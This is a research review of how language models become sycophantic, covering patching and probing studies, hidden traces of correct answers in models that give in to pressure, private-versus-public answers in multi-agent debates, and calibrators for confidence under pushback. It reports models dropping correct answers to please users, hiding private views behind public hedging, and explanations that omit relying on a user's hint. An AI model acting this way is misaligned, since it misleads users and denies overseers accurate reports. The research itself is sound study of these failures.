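Activation patching tests for cause by copying a hidden state from one run of a model into another. Copying Llama's state from the run without an opinion into the run with one reduced agreement by 36%, and the reverse copy raised agreement to 47%. But the copied state came from the last of Llama's 32 layers, where the hidden state already determines the output. The experiment therefore confirms that the two runs end in different states, but gives little evidence of where the difference began.

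### Where the opinion enters

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, patched every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B in turn. They used science questions that each model answered correctly on its own but got wrong once a user named a wrong option. To include a case where the answer letter changes for a good reason, they also made versions with no user opinion in which the correct option and a wrong one swapped letters.

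They copied the final token's state from the plain question into each of the other two versions and measured how far the original letter recovered. If Δ is the original letter's logit minus the new letter's,

recovery = (Δ patched − Δ changed) / (Δ plain − Δ changed).

Suppose the original letter leads by 4 logits on the plain question and trails by 3 after the opinion. A patch that brings it back to a lead of 0.5 logits restores 3.5 of the 7 logits lost, so the recovery is 0.5.

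In Llama, patching the letter-swapped version had almost no effect before layer 17, so the model apparently selects its answer from that layer onwards. The logit lens showed the same boundary. But in the version with an opinion, recovery began at about layer 12, so the opinion had already affected the final token's state several layers before the logit lens could detect any preference.

Chen and colleagues traced this early effect to particular attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Patching four of Llama's heads cut the rate of sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%. Switching off a single head raised accuracy by up to 44% when the opinion was present and lowered accuracy on plain questions by at most 6%. In Mistral and Gemma, the effect was spread over more heads.

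Copying a word from the conversation can't be the only reason a supplied answer becomes more likely. When the user described an option without using any of its words (for hydrogen, "the lightest and most abundant element"), eight of Llama's ten most influential heads were the same as before. Eight also matched when the user disputed the model's first answer and named another. The heads seem to point to the option the user prefers, since transplanting their output into an unrelated question did little to raise the probability of the original suggestion.

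Part of this mechanism exists before preference training. Seven of the ten strongest early heads were the same in the base and chat versions of Llama, but their average effect was 0.051 in the base version and 0.116 in the chat version. The later heads that retrieve answers had nearly the same effect in both.

### When the user names no alternative

When a challenge names no alternative answer, as in "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", only four of Llama's ten most influential early heads are the same as when it does name one. Probes on several of the heads specific to this kind of challenge could recover the original correct answer during the second turn. Chen and colleagues infer that these heads suppress the original answer, which leaves room for another.

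In this case the model does retain something of its first answer while abandoning it. That alone isn't surprising, because the first answer is still in the conversation and was correct in every example analysed. The stronger evidence is that replacing these heads' outputs with those from before the challenge moved the model back towards its first answer. The finding also has a narrow base, because Gemma gave way to the empty challenge on only 0.8% of the questions, too few to analyse.

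The two mechanisms fit the behaviour in Tran's experiment, where an answer supplied by the user largely determined the model's next answer, and an empty challenge mostly turned right answers into various wrong ones. They also mean that a monitor built to detect a user's stated opinion could miss an empty challenge.

### Following the preference through written reasoning

Models that reason before answering have more time to change course. Duszenko (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, followed four such models, of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, through science questions they could usually answer. The user first chatted for several turns, often revealing a personal stake, and then suggested a wrong answer. At the end of each sentence of reasoning, Duszenko appended "the answer is:" with each option and computed

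log [ P(correct answer) / P(user's answer) ].

A positive log-ratio favours the correct answer. In one example, the user says a tsunami destroyed their grandmother's village and suggests "tidal waves and sedimentation" as the events found at plate boundaries. The model begins well, but in the fifth sentence it mentions the village and says it is leaning towards the user's answer. The log-ratio drops from +5.4 to −2.4. If the logarithms are natural, the odds change from about 220 to 1 in favour of the correct answer to about 11 to 1 against it.

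The drop reveals less than it seems to, because the model has just written that it leans towards the wrong answer, and some of the change may come from staying consistent with that text. Duszenko uses a better test of whether a sentence matters, completing the reasoning 20 times from just before the sentence and 20 times from just after it. A sentence counts as a sycophantic anchor if including it lowers the share of correct final answers by at least 50 percentage points.

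Duszenko then trained regressors to predict the log-ratio from the hidden state at the end of each sentence. R² is the share of the variation that a regressor explains:

| Model | R², linear | R², small neural network |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Falcon-H1R-7B | 0.14 | 0.58 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.21 | 0.54 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.28 | 0.48 |

Hidden states therefore contain a fair amount of information about how far the model currently leans towards the user. Neighbouring sentences have similar ratios, so these figures would be too high if training and test sentences came from the same reasoning trace. The target is an answer probability, so a good prediction shows that researchers can estimate that probability without appending a question. It doesn't show that the model holds a separate opinion.

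A classifier that saw only the text sometimes detected anchors as well as a probe on the hidden states. With a looser threshold of 20 points, the probe reached 91.9% accuracy on the Llama model and the text classifier reached 76.7%. The two were level on the larger Qwen model, and the text classifier did better on Falcon, at 75.9% against 67.2%. The Falcon result may be because that model stores part of its working memory outside the states that Duszenko probed.

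Duszenko also concludes that sycophancy develops during the reasoning and isn't fixed by the prompt. Probes at the end of the prompt were right 55% to 68% of the time, compared with 73% to 78% at the anchor. The increase supports gradual development, but 68% is well above chance, so in some models the prompt probably creates a bias before the reasoning starts.

### A fact that nobody states

All these methods look for the answer itself, which is what the user is trying to change. Ni and Zou (2026) first tried the same approach in *Silent Dissent*. They told an agent which letter to report regardless of its own answer, then looked for its preferred letter in the hidden state at a layer chosen beforehand. The preferred letter did not rank first in any of the 1,000 cases, although it was known to differ from the reported one. A method that fails this check can't show that a model has been sincerely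 persuaded.

So they looked instead for traces of an unstated intermediate step. Finding "the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located" means first identifying the country, Spain, and then its capital, Madrid. Nobody in the conversation mentions Spain, the bridge between the two steps. If peers all say "Rome" and the agent repeats it, a trace of Spain in the agent's hidden state would show that it was still working out the first step of the correct answer.

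Each agent completed such a statement alone. Three scripted peers then gave the same wrong answer, taken from another true fact, and the agent completed the statement again. Ni and Zou used only facts for which the model got both the separate steps and the combined statement right, and these made up 3% to 9% of the collection. Most of the agents that gave in did so on facts less famous than the example, such as the country of a person's birth city. In three of the four models, no agent gave in on a capital.

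They decoded the hidden state with the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The logit lens assumes that every layer stores information in the same format. The Jacobian lens estimates a translation from each layer to the last. For many prompts, it measures how a small change in the hidden state at layer ℓ would change the final state at the same and later tokens, and averages the results into one matrix:

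J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

p_ℓ = softmax( W · norm( J_ℓ h_ℓ ) )

Averaging over contexts picks out words that the hidden state generally makes the model more likely to say, including words it may not say this time. The lens reads only single tokens, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that it is informative only in intermediate layers, about 38% to 92% of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5.

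The retention score is the share of readings in which the bridge ranks among the top 100 tokens, minus the same share for an unrelated control. If Spain appeared in the top 100 in 30% of readings and an unrelated country in 5%, the score would be 0.25. Ni and Zou fixed the layers and hypotheses for each model before collecting its test data. These are the scores for agents that gave in:

| Model | Agents that gave in | Jacobian lens | Logit lens |
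|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 0.00 |

In three models, agents that repeated the wrong answer still had a detectable trace of the bridge. Ni and Zou call these agents silent dissenters. The trace is weak in all but the smallest model, and that model's score is based on only 54 agents. With a stricter cut-off of the top 10 tokens, retention fell to 0.12 for Qwen3.5-4B and to zero for the others. In every model, the trace was weaker when agents gave in than when their peers agreed with them on the same questions.

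The advantage over the logit lens also depends partly on the cut-off. When Ni and Zou compared exact ranks, both lenses placed the bridge above the control by similar amounts in Qwen3.6-27B, and the logit lens did slightly better in Gemma. A researcher who didn't find the bridge in the logit lens's top 100 could therefore wrongly conclude that the model had dropped it.

### Hiding the earlier answer

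The agent's first answer stayed in the conversation, so the model could have worked backwards from "Madrid" to "Spain". To rule this out, Ni and Zou replaced that answer with "(answer submitted)". In another version, the agent had never answered.

| Model | Gave in: visible, hidden, never answered | Retention: visible, hidden, never answered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8%, 89%, 62% | 0.85, 0.43, 0.50 |
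| Qwen3.6-27B | 39%, 73%, 77% | 0.22, 0.29, 0.28 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25%, 36%, 43% | 0.24, 0.37, 0.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90%, 71%, 60% | 0.03, 0.25, 0.39 |

The trace appeared in all four models, including Llama, so these models can compute the bridge from the question alone. Hiding the answer made the agents give in more often in three of the models and less often in Llama. Gemma 3 12B likewise gave in more often when Kumaran and colleagues hid its first choice of latitude.

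A trace might have no influence on the answer. To test this, Ni and Zou added the bridge's direction to the hidden states of agents that had given in, and checked whether the original answer became the most likely one again. It did in 41% of cases for Qwen3.5-4B and 19% for Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 8% and 9% when they added an unrelated bridge's direction. The original answer returned in at most 4% of cases for Gemma, no better than the control, and in none for Llama.

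Adding the direction of the answer itself restored the answer in 66% to 98% of cases in every model, so a faulty injection method doesn't explain the failures in Gemma and Llama. Gemma's bridge was about as readable as Qwen3.6-27B's, but adding it had no measurable effect. Gemma may use the bridge at another token or in a form that one added direction doesn't reproduce, or it may not use the bridge at all by then. The positive result for Qwen3.6-27B is also uncertain, because Ni and Zou chose the best injection strength afterwards and the uncertainty intervals for the true and unrelated bridges touch.

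### Why a retained premise is not a retained belief

An agent that processes "Spain" while answering "Rome" need not believe that the answer is Madrid. The question mentions the Sagrada Familia, and the model may compute its country as a routine part of reading the question. The clearest evidence comes from the version in which the agent had never answered, because it still processed "Spain" with no earlier answer to retain.

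On average, agents that gave in also represented the bridge behind their peers' answer, with scores of 0.40, 0.16 and 0.21 in the two Qwen models and Gemma. If representing a premise amounted to believing the answer that follows from it, these groups of agents would have believed both answers. An unstated premise also doesn't have the same effect as a stated one. Only 6% of Qwen3.6-27B's agents gave in when their peers named the right bridge and then drew a wrong answer from it, compared with 39% when the peers just stated the wrong answer.

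A missing trace of the original answer doesn't show that a model changed its mind, either. When a coordinator required all agents to assert a wrong bridge whatever they believed, the original bridge scored 0.25 in Qwen3.5-4B and between 0 and 0.04 in the other models, even though nothing had persuaded the agents to abandon it. A model that has been told what to say may not need to work out its own answer.

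The traces also didn't help identify correct answers. Ni and Zou let three copies of each model debate freely, then took a vote using the answer that the Jacobian lens ranked highest in each copy. In the first round after the opening answers, this vote was 2 to 8 percentage points less accurate than a vote on the stated answers in all four models. The bridge score also doesn't give the probability that an answer is right, so it can't be used as a confidence signal.

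### False in private, unspoken in public

Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Believed but Not Said*, found a mismatch in the opposite direction. Ten agents running on the same model discussed a factual question for 16 rounds. In some discussions, the researchers instructed one or three of the agents to keep arguing for a plausible false answer. After every round, they asked each ordinary agent the question in a separate call that the others couldn't see. Another model labelled whether the agent's statements in the discussion endorsed, rejected, hedged on or ignored the false answer.

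With three attackers, averaged over six models and three question sets, ordinary agents privately gave the false answer in 51.6% of the turns after they had seen it, but publicly endorsed it in only 19.7%. When their private answer was false, agents publicly endorsed the false claim in 34.3% of turns, ignored it or hedged in 57.8%, and rejected it in 7.4%. When their private answer was still true, they endorsed the false claim in 2.3% of turns.

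By the final round, the share of ordinary agents that privately gave the false answer was 60.5% with three attackers, 44.8% with one and 0.6% with none. Knowing the correct answer did little to prevent this. Two of the models, Hy3 and GPT-OSS-120B, each knew 85% of the answers in one question set, but with three attackers Hy3 gave up 25% of those answers and GPT-OSS-120B gave up 80%.

The researchers had privately asked agents to answer using "your knowledge and what was discussed", so a false answer might only have summarised the discussion. They therefore went back to the saved discussions and asked agents for the answer "you yourself believe is correct". Of the false answers, 86.4% stayed false and 9.1% became true. Hiding which messages each agent had written made no difference, so consistency with its earlier statements doesn't explain the result.

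The timing of the question doesn't explain the gap either. An agent could have spoken first and changed its answer only after hearing later speakers, but 87.7% of the false answers recorded after a round had also been false before it. The labels are a bigger concern, because subtle endorsements in a free discussion are easy to miss, and missing them would make the gap look larger than it is.

The two studies differ in almost every respect that could matter:

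| | Ni and Zou | Huang, Zou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of pressure | All peers, each repeating one sentence | One or three agents out of ten, arguing for 16 rounds |
| What the agent says publicly | Must complete a factual statement | Can ask questions, hedge or change the subject |
| Private measure | Hidden state, with no question asked | Written answer to a question, with the recent discussion in view |
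| What it detects | An intermediate fact the model is processing | The answer the model gives in that context |

The public task probably accounts for much of the reversal. An agent that must complete a sentence can't stay neutral, so giving in is always visible, whereas an agent in a discussion can move towards the false answer without saying so. Huang, Zou and colleagues object that free discussion can't be the whole explanation, because agents with true private answers rejected the false claim in 61.9% of turns, far more often than agents with false private answers endorsed it. But repeating a claim that someone else has already made adds less to a conversation than correcting an error does.

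Whether the pressure comes from a majority or a minority may also matter. Huang, Zou and colleagues cite research on people in which majorities mostly change what others say publicly, while persistent minorities change private judgements more. The results fit that pattern, since their attackers were a minority and Ni and Zou's peers were unanimous, but neither experiment varied this factor while keeping the others fixed.

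In these studies, the word "private" refers to different things. At the same moment, an agent could have a trace of Spain in its hidden state, answer "Rome" when questioned privately and say nothing definite to the group, so the studies don't contradict each other. Applying the Jacobian lens during the private question would show how often this happens.

The private answers also depend on the conversation. Only 0.2% of them were false before the discussion, which did not change the model's weights. Without the transcript, the same model would presumably answer as it did at the start, much as Dutta and colleagues' models mostly recovered in a fresh chat. "Belief" here can only mean the answer a model gives with that discussion in its context.

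### What a later question can establish

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, raises a more general objection to questions asked afterwards. The question becomes part of the text the model processes, so the reply shows what the model favours after reading the question but doesn't establish that it had the same preference earlier.

Shkolnikov demonstrates this with a guessing game in which Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B were told to secretly choose one of ten numbered options and reply only "DONE". Every run had the same text up to that point, and therefore the same internal state, so no run could contain a choice of its own. When asked later, the models still named a choice, and their answers were spread over the ten options. The answers also changed when the question was repeated, which could easily be mistaken for a drifting belief.

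In the control, the prompt stated the secret choice. The models gave that choice about 99.9% of the probability, and the drift almost disappeared. So models can keep and report hidden information when it exists, but a reader can't tell from their reports whether it existed.

The objection applies directly to an overseer who asks the model, after a user's challenge, how sure it was at first. The reply may reflect the challenge rather than any earlier assessment. Duszenko's appended phrase and the private questions of Huang, Zou and colleagues have the same limitation, because both measure the model's current preference.

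Shkolnikov doesn't deny that models have belief-like internal states, and several controls can help identify them. The simplest is to measure before the event that might change the result. An overseer can ask for first-answer confidence in a copy of the conversation that stops before the user's objection. Huang, Zou and colleagues did this kind of check for the first speaker in each round, whose private answer they collected before anyone spoke. About 56% of the false answers in this group still went with hedging or silence in public.

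Reading a model's hidden state avoids asking it another question, but the method needs to be checked. One check is whether it finds private content that is already known, as with Shkolnikov's stated secret. Ni and Zou's letter reading failed this check. Another is whether the supposed trace of an earlier event disappears when that event is removed. Ni and Zou's bridge remained even when the agent had never answered, so it can't be a record of an earlier commitment. A reading of stated confidence would need similar checks, since Miao and Ungar could move that signal with general remarks about the model's ability.

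Patching can test, without asking the model, whether an earlier state affects a later response. Chen and colleagues recorded the outputs of attention heads just before the first answer, inserted them just before the second, and measured how much this restored the first answer. A similar experiment could record the hidden state right after "Neptune", where Kumaran and colleagues found signs of a cached confidence rating, and insert it into another conversation with the same objection. If the later rating followed the inserted state, the model would be drawing on an assessment it had made before the user objected.

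## Recalibrating confidence for conversations with pushback

If pushback makes a confidence signal misleading, researchers can try to correct it with a calibrator, a small model that turns the signal into an estimated chance that the answer is right. Zhang and colleagues trained one for conversations in which a user keeps objecting. They first measured how far ordinary confidence signals drift from accuracy after one objection.

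### Calibration error by turn

They put short factual questions to Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B and asked for answers of one to four words. The user then replied with a message drawn at random from a set of eight. Seven of these were empty challenges, such as "Are you certain about that?", and the eighth suggested a different answer. These are the results for Llama on TriviaQA:

| Signal | ECE, first answer | ECE, after one objection |
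|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | 0.064 | 0.264 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.198 | 0.281 |
| Stated confidence | 0.220 | 0.417 |
| P(True) | 0.229 | 0.325 |

Sequence likelihood was by far the best calibrated of the four measures before any pushback, but it lost most of that lead after one objection. Across three models and three question sets, its ECE rose in all nine combinations, and the ECEs of stated confidence and P(True) each rose in eight.

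Pooling the turns would have hidden much of this. When Zhang and colleagues put the answers from every turn into the same bins, Llama's likelihood had an ECE of only 0.094. Suppose a model always has a confidence of 0.80 and gets 95% of its first answers and 65% of its second answers right. With equal numbers of each, the pooled ECE is zero, even though the model's confidence is off by 0.15 at both turns. However, a model that is perfectly calibrated at every turn is also calibrated when the turns are pooled.

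In 23.7% of the conversations where Llama's likelihood rose, its answer went from right to wrong, so a rise is no reassurance that the answer is correct. A rise isn't necessarily a warning sign either, because right answers might become wrong just as often when likelihood falls.

Some of the increase in ECE comes from falling accuracy, but another comparison shows that the text of the conversation also matters. Zhang and colleagues took the answers given after the objection and computed their likelihood again, this time straight after the original question, with the rest of the conversation left out:

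| Model | ECE, full conversation | ECE, question and new answer only |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.264 | 0.081 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.334 | 0.247 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.155 | 0.103 |

Both columns score second-turn answers, so a fall in accuracy can't explain the gap between them. For Llama, leaving out the conversation removed nearly all of the damage and required no training. This result covers only calibration, and Kim and Kang found that likelihood computed after a bare question can be poor at ranking right answers above wrong ones. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* found that the form of the conversation also affects confidence when the user is helpful. Its models were about equally accurate whether clues arrived over several turns or in one summary, but their confidence signals behaved very differently in the two cases.

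### A calibrator that learns each turn separately

Zhang and colleagues call their calibrator MTCal. It leaves the language model unchanged and works as follows:

1. The language model reads the conversation, and MTCal averages the last layer's hidden states over all the tokens to get a single vector z.
2. A small neural network turns the vector into a confidence, c = W₂ φ(W₁z + b₁) + b₂, where φ is a simple nonlinear function and training sets the weights W and b.
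3. To make the training targets, the researchers sort the answers from each turn into bins by sequence likelihood and compute the share of right answers in each bin.
4. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average of (share − c)².

If 100 second-turn answers have likelihoods between 0.8 and 0.9 and 40 of them are right, the target for all 100 is 0.40. First answers in the same range might have a target of 0.85. The researchers use these shares as targets because they can't train on ECE directly. ECE sorts answers into bins, and this step provides no useful gradient for training.

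MTCal was trained on 800 questions per set, with another 200 used to choose the best version and 1,000 to test it. On TriviaQA, its ECE was 0.050 for Llama's first answers and 0.023 after an objection, and 0.077 and 0.031 for Qwen. A variant with the same network but targets pooled across turns had ECEs of 0.066 and 0.213 for Llama, so most of MTCal's benefit came from keeping the turns separate.

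The targets do little to train MTCal to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, because every answer in a bin has the same target. A calibrator that ignored the answer and always reported the average accuracy for that turn would have an ECE of zero. For Llama on TriviaQA, MTCal cut the pooled ECE from 0.094 to 0.033, but the Brier score, which also depends on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, improved only from 0.222 to 0.200. Zhang and colleagues don't report AUROC, so their results don't show whether MTCal helps an overseer decide which answers to check.

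### New questions, familiar objections

MTCal carried over to new subjects. After training on TriviaQA, it was only slightly worse on the other two question sets than a version trained on those sets. It also clearly beat Platt scaling, a standard method that fits an S-shaped curve that maps a signal to accuracy.

However, the objections all came from the same eight messages, so Zhang and colleagues tested unfamiliar questions but not new kinds of pressure. Their users never claimed expertise, agreed with the model or deliberately supplied the right answer. The last omission could matter a lot because in Tran's experiment, Qwen2.5-7B was right far more often after a challenge that named the right answer than after an empty one. If a calibrator has learned from empty challenges that second answers are mostly wrong, it could assign far too little confidence to an answer the model gives after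 accepting a valid correction. MTCal may be able to use the hidden states to distinguish the two situations, but nobody has trained it to do so.

The later turns also come from a selected group of conversations, because Zhang and colleagues ended each conversation when the model changed its answer or after five turns. Every answer scored at the third turn or later comes from a conversation in which the model had already kept its answer at least once.

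In one example, a model asked for the first monarch of the House of Lancaster answers "Henry IV" and repeats it after two objections. MTCal's confidence rises from 0.65 to 0.69 to 0.75, then drops to 0.44 when the model switches to "Henry of Grosmont". An insult contains no evidence about Henry IV, but the fact that the model keeps its answer after one can be evidence that the answer is right. If a model keeps 80% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones when challenged, a confidence of 0.65 should rise to 0.52 / (0.52 + 0.21), or 0.71, after it keeps its answer. The same rise would mislead an overseer if the model kept its wrong answers as often as its right ones.

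### Using the scores to choose the answer

Zhang and colleagues also use MTCal to change what the model says, in a method they call ConfChat. At each step of writing a reply, ConfChat takes the five most probable next tokens, adds each one to the text so far and has MTCal rate the result. A candidate token y then gets the score

s(y) = λ p(y) + (1 − λ) c(y),

where p is the token's probability, c is MTCal's confidence and λ is 0.4. From the second turn on, ConfChat scores candidates twice, once as a reply to the original question and once as a reply to the whole conversation. It adds the two scores and picks the highest total. A token that makes only one of the two shortlists keeps its single score.

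Suppose the token probability of "Neptune" falls from 0.70 to 0.08 after the user objects, while that of "Uranus" rises from 0.20 to 0.90. Suppose also that MTCal gives "Neptune" 0.65 before the objection and 0.50 after it, and "Uranus" 0.30 and then 0.35. "Neptune" scores 0.67 before the objection and 0.33 after it, for a total of 1.00, and "Uranus" scores 0.26 and then 0.57, for a total of 0.83. The model keeps "Neptune", even though "Uranus" has a much higher token probability after the objection.

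ConfChat raised accuracy at the first turn by an average of 1.3% and kept Llama's accuracy fairly stable over later turns. It did better than either warning the model about malicious users in a prompt or writing the model's likelihood into the conversation. But it is slower, because MTCal must rate five candidates at every step, and it needs access to the model's hidden states.

Adding the first-turn scores favors the original answer whether or not it is right. This helps when the user is wrong, as in these tests, but it could also block good corrections, much as Dutta and colleagues' policy of re-asking in fresh chats did. A fair test would also include cases where the user is right.

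### Why two studies of the same model disagree

Tran's four-signal experiment also tested Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA. The two studies agree about likelihood but not about the other signals:

| Signal | ECE, Zhang and colleagues | ECE, Tran |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | 0.241 → 0.334 | 0.230 → 0.411 |
| P(True) | 0.314 → 0.383 | 0.220 → 0.203 |
| Stated confidence | 0.436 → 0.582 | 0.497 → 0.375 |

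Differences in token sampling and the number of questions probably don't explain the conflicting results on stated confidence. Tran always took the most likely token and scored 195 questions, while Zhang and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and tested 1,000. These choices add noise, but they are unlikely to turn a rise of 0.15 into a fall of 0.12.

The messages also differed: every challenge in Tran's comparison named a wrong answer, while most in the other study named no answer. But Tran also tried an empty challenge, which named no answer, and the gap between the studies remained. Accuracy fell from 59% to 30% and average stated confidence from about 0.28 to 0.12, so the difference between them shrank from 0.31 to 0.18. An empty challenge would probably have lowered Tran's ECE as well.

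The most likely reason is that the models in the two studies started out miscalibrated in opposite directions. Tran's model was underconfident on average. Zhang and colleagues don't report average stated confidence, but their figures suggest overconfidence. If a model is underconfident in every bin, its ECE can't exceed its accuracy. An ECE of 0.582 would then require at least 58% of the answers to be right after persuasion, about the same share that Tran's model got right before persuasion.

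The direction matters because accuracy falls after persuasion. Take two invented models whose accuracy drops from 55% to 40% and whose stated confidence never changes:

| Stated confidence | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|
| Always 98% | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Always 5% | 0.50 | 0.35 |

The first row nearly matches the results of Zhang and colleagues, and the second is close to Tran's. This is only a sketch, because the real reports varied and some of Tran's bins were overconfident. It shows that both results could come from the same loss of accuracy, even if the model's stated confidence responds to a challenge in the same way in both cases.

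The wording of the request could have determined the direction of the result. Tran's separate confidence field may explain the oddly low averages, but Zhang and colleagues don't give the wording of their request. Running both prompts on the same transcripts and reporting average confidence alongside ECE would settle the question.

In an older file of Tran's results, ECE falls from 0.582 to 0.435, almost exactly the reverse of the other study's result, but the match is a coincidence. The confidences in that file were divided by 100 when they were already between 0 and 1. This left them close to zero, so the reported ECE was little more than the model's accuracy at each turn.

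### When errors became easier to predict

Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani (2024) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, the first study of how sycophancy affects confidence estimates. They added suggestions such as "I think the answer is x" to the question itself. The models had to predict how unfinished conversations would end, for example whether both sides would be satisfied with a negotiation, and answer difficult exam and reasoning questions.

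They compared stated confidence on a scale from 1 to 10 with the total probability of the answer's tokens. They converted each signal Z into an estimated chance P of being right with Platt scaling,

log( P / (1 − P) ) = αZ + β,

choosing α and β to fit a set of questions with known answers. Then they varied how often the user's suggestion was right. The table gives their results for answer probability on the forecasting task. The last column is a calculation from their accuracy figures, and gives the Brier score of a forecaster who ignores the signal and always reports the average accuracy.

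| Suggestions that were right | Accuracy with suggestion | Brier, no suggestion | Brier, with suggestion | Brier, always reporting the accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.286 | 0.186 | 0.162 |
| 25% | 37% | 0.262 | 0.238 | 0.233 |
| 75% | 70% | 0.256 | 0.219 | 0.210 |
| 100% | 86% | 0.276 | 0.142 | 0.118 |

The four models averaged 56% accuracy without a suggestion. Wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy to 20%, but the Brier score improved from 0.286 to 0.186. Scores for stated confidence followed the same pattern. On the exam and reasoning questions, the Brier score for answer probability improved clearly when most suggestions were right and hardly changed when most were wrong.

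Sicilia and colleagues explain that a sycophantic model's results become more uniform. If nearly every answer is wrong, "probably wrong" is a good forecast. They add that the signals must also have remained informative, or the scores could have got worse. The last column makes that less convincing, because a forecaster with no signal would have done slightly better in every row.

The result depends on refitting the scale. For each share of right suggestions, Sicilia and colleagues refitted α and β on data with the same share, so the scale reflected how reliable that group of users was. The same scale covered prompts with and without suggestions, which also explains the poor scores in the "no suggestion" column. When all the suggestions were wrong, the refitted scale lowered confidence to match the frequent errors, even on questions where nobody had misled the model. A Brier score of 0.286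 is worse than the 0.25 from always stating 50% confidence.

The share of a deployed assistant's users who are right is unknown. A scale fitted to users who were always wrong would give a confidence of around 20%. With users who were always right, the models were 86% accurate, so that confidence would be about 66 percentage points too low.

This also resolves most of the conflict with Zhang and colleagues' findings. Their raw signals got worse after persuasion because they weren't adjusted for the drop in accuracy. MTCal, which learned the accuracy for each turn, often had a lower ECE after the objection than before. Calibration is easier when the training and test data come from the same mix of users.

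### Including the user's behaviour

Sicilia and colleagues use this dependence on the user in a method called SyRoUP, which adds a description of the user's behaviour to Platt scaling:

log( P / (1 − P) ) = αZ + γ₁·u + Z(γ₂·u) + β

Here u records which of four things the user did: made no suggestion, made one without saying how sure they were, made one and said they were about 20% sure, or made one and said they were about 80% sure. For each behaviour, the γ₁ term raises or lowers the estimate, and the γ₂ term changes how much weight the signal gets.

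Suppose ordinary Platt scaling assigns log-odds of 0.4 to an answer, a 60% chance of being right. If answers that follow an "80% sure" suggestion are right more often, SyRoUP might add 0.7 to the log-odds, giving 75%. After a "20% sure" suggestion, it might instead subtract 0.9, giving 38%.

The researchers scored both methods by the share of variation in correctness that they explained, compared with always reporting the average accuracy. On the forecasting task, they simulated calibrated users, who were right 20% of the time when they said they were 20% sure and 80% of the time when they said 80%, and uncalibrated users, who were right half the time however confident they said they were.

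| Signal | Calibrated users: Platt, SyRoUP | Uncalibrated users: Platt, SyRoUP |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1.0%, 2.2% | 0.9%, 0.1% |
| Answer probability | −0.6%, 5.0% | −0.1%, 0.2% |

SyRoUP helped only when the user's confidence was informative. The models tended to follow the user, so a reliable user's confidence was also a clue to whether the model was right. Even the best result in the table explained only 5% of the variation.

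SyRoUP's description of the user also leaves out whether the model's answer matches the user's suggestion. SyRoUP therefore makes the same adjustment whether the model agrees or disagrees with an "80% sure" user, although the model's answer should be much more likely to be correct when it agrees with a user who is usually right. An overseer could easily add this information by comparing the two answers.

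The model's own explanation is a poor substitute for such a record. In a small study with six graduate students, Sicilia and colleagues found that only 1.5% of Qwen2 72B's explanations mentioned relying on a user's suggestion. The students didn't find explanations influenced by a wrong suggestion significantly less convincing, whether or not they could see the model's stated confidence.

### Correcting the estimate before and after the evidence

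Two of these researchers later worked with Atwell and colleagues on a correction for cases where the final probability has no known right answer. Their method first adjusts the model's initial probabilities to match how often the outcomes occur, using isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never falls. It then applies the same correction to the probability the model gives after seeing new evidence, by scaling the odds.

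Suppose a model gives an outcome a 50% probability, then raises it to 70% after new evidence. If outcomes it rates at 50% happen only 30% of the time, correcting the first estimate to 30% multiplies its odds by 0.43. Applying the same factor to the second estimate lowers it from 70% to 50%. Correcting only the first estimate would leave a jump from 30% to 70%, a much larger update than the model made. This is why Atwell and colleagues warn that correcting the first estimate alone can make a model less consistent.

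They report that the method significantly reduced the models' departures from Bayes' rule. Training models to prefer consistent updates reduced both those departures and the extra shift towards the user's view. But a consistent probability can still be wrong, so neither result shows that the corrected probabilities are better at identifying correct answers.

### Training a model to be sycophantic

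Calibrators treat the problem after training. If training for agreement damages a model's probabilities, developers would also have a reason to change the training. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) tested whether it does by comparing three versions of Qwen3-8B. One had no further training, one was trained on 3,000 trivia questions with correct answers, and the third was trained on prompts in which a user proposed a wrong answer. Its reward was +1 for agreeing, −1 for disagreeing and +0.2 for anything else, plus a bonus of up to 0.5 for words such as "certainly" and "definitely".

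Sahoo then gave all three versions the same 1,000 multiple-choice exam questions and read the probabilities of the answer letters:

| Version | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 55.6% | 0.097 | 0.060 |
| Correct answers | 53.9% | 0.099 | 0.037 |
| Rewarded for agreeing | 54.9% | 0.103 | 0.042 |

The sycophantic version had the highest ECE, but the differences are too small to support the "collapse" in the title. If the training had no effect, a gap at least as large as the one between the sycophantic and untrained versions would appear by chance 38% of the time (p = 0.38). The comparison with the version trained on correct answers gave p = 0.41. Sahoo reports both figures and calls the effect directional but not statistically significant.

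The last column shows results after matrix scaling, a more flexible method related to temperature scaling, tested on 800 of the questions. Sahoo argues that recalibration couldn't fully repair the sycophantic model, because the model's ECE stayed above that of the version trained on correct answers. But the gap is only 0.005, and the sycophantic version ended up better calibrated than the model with no further training.

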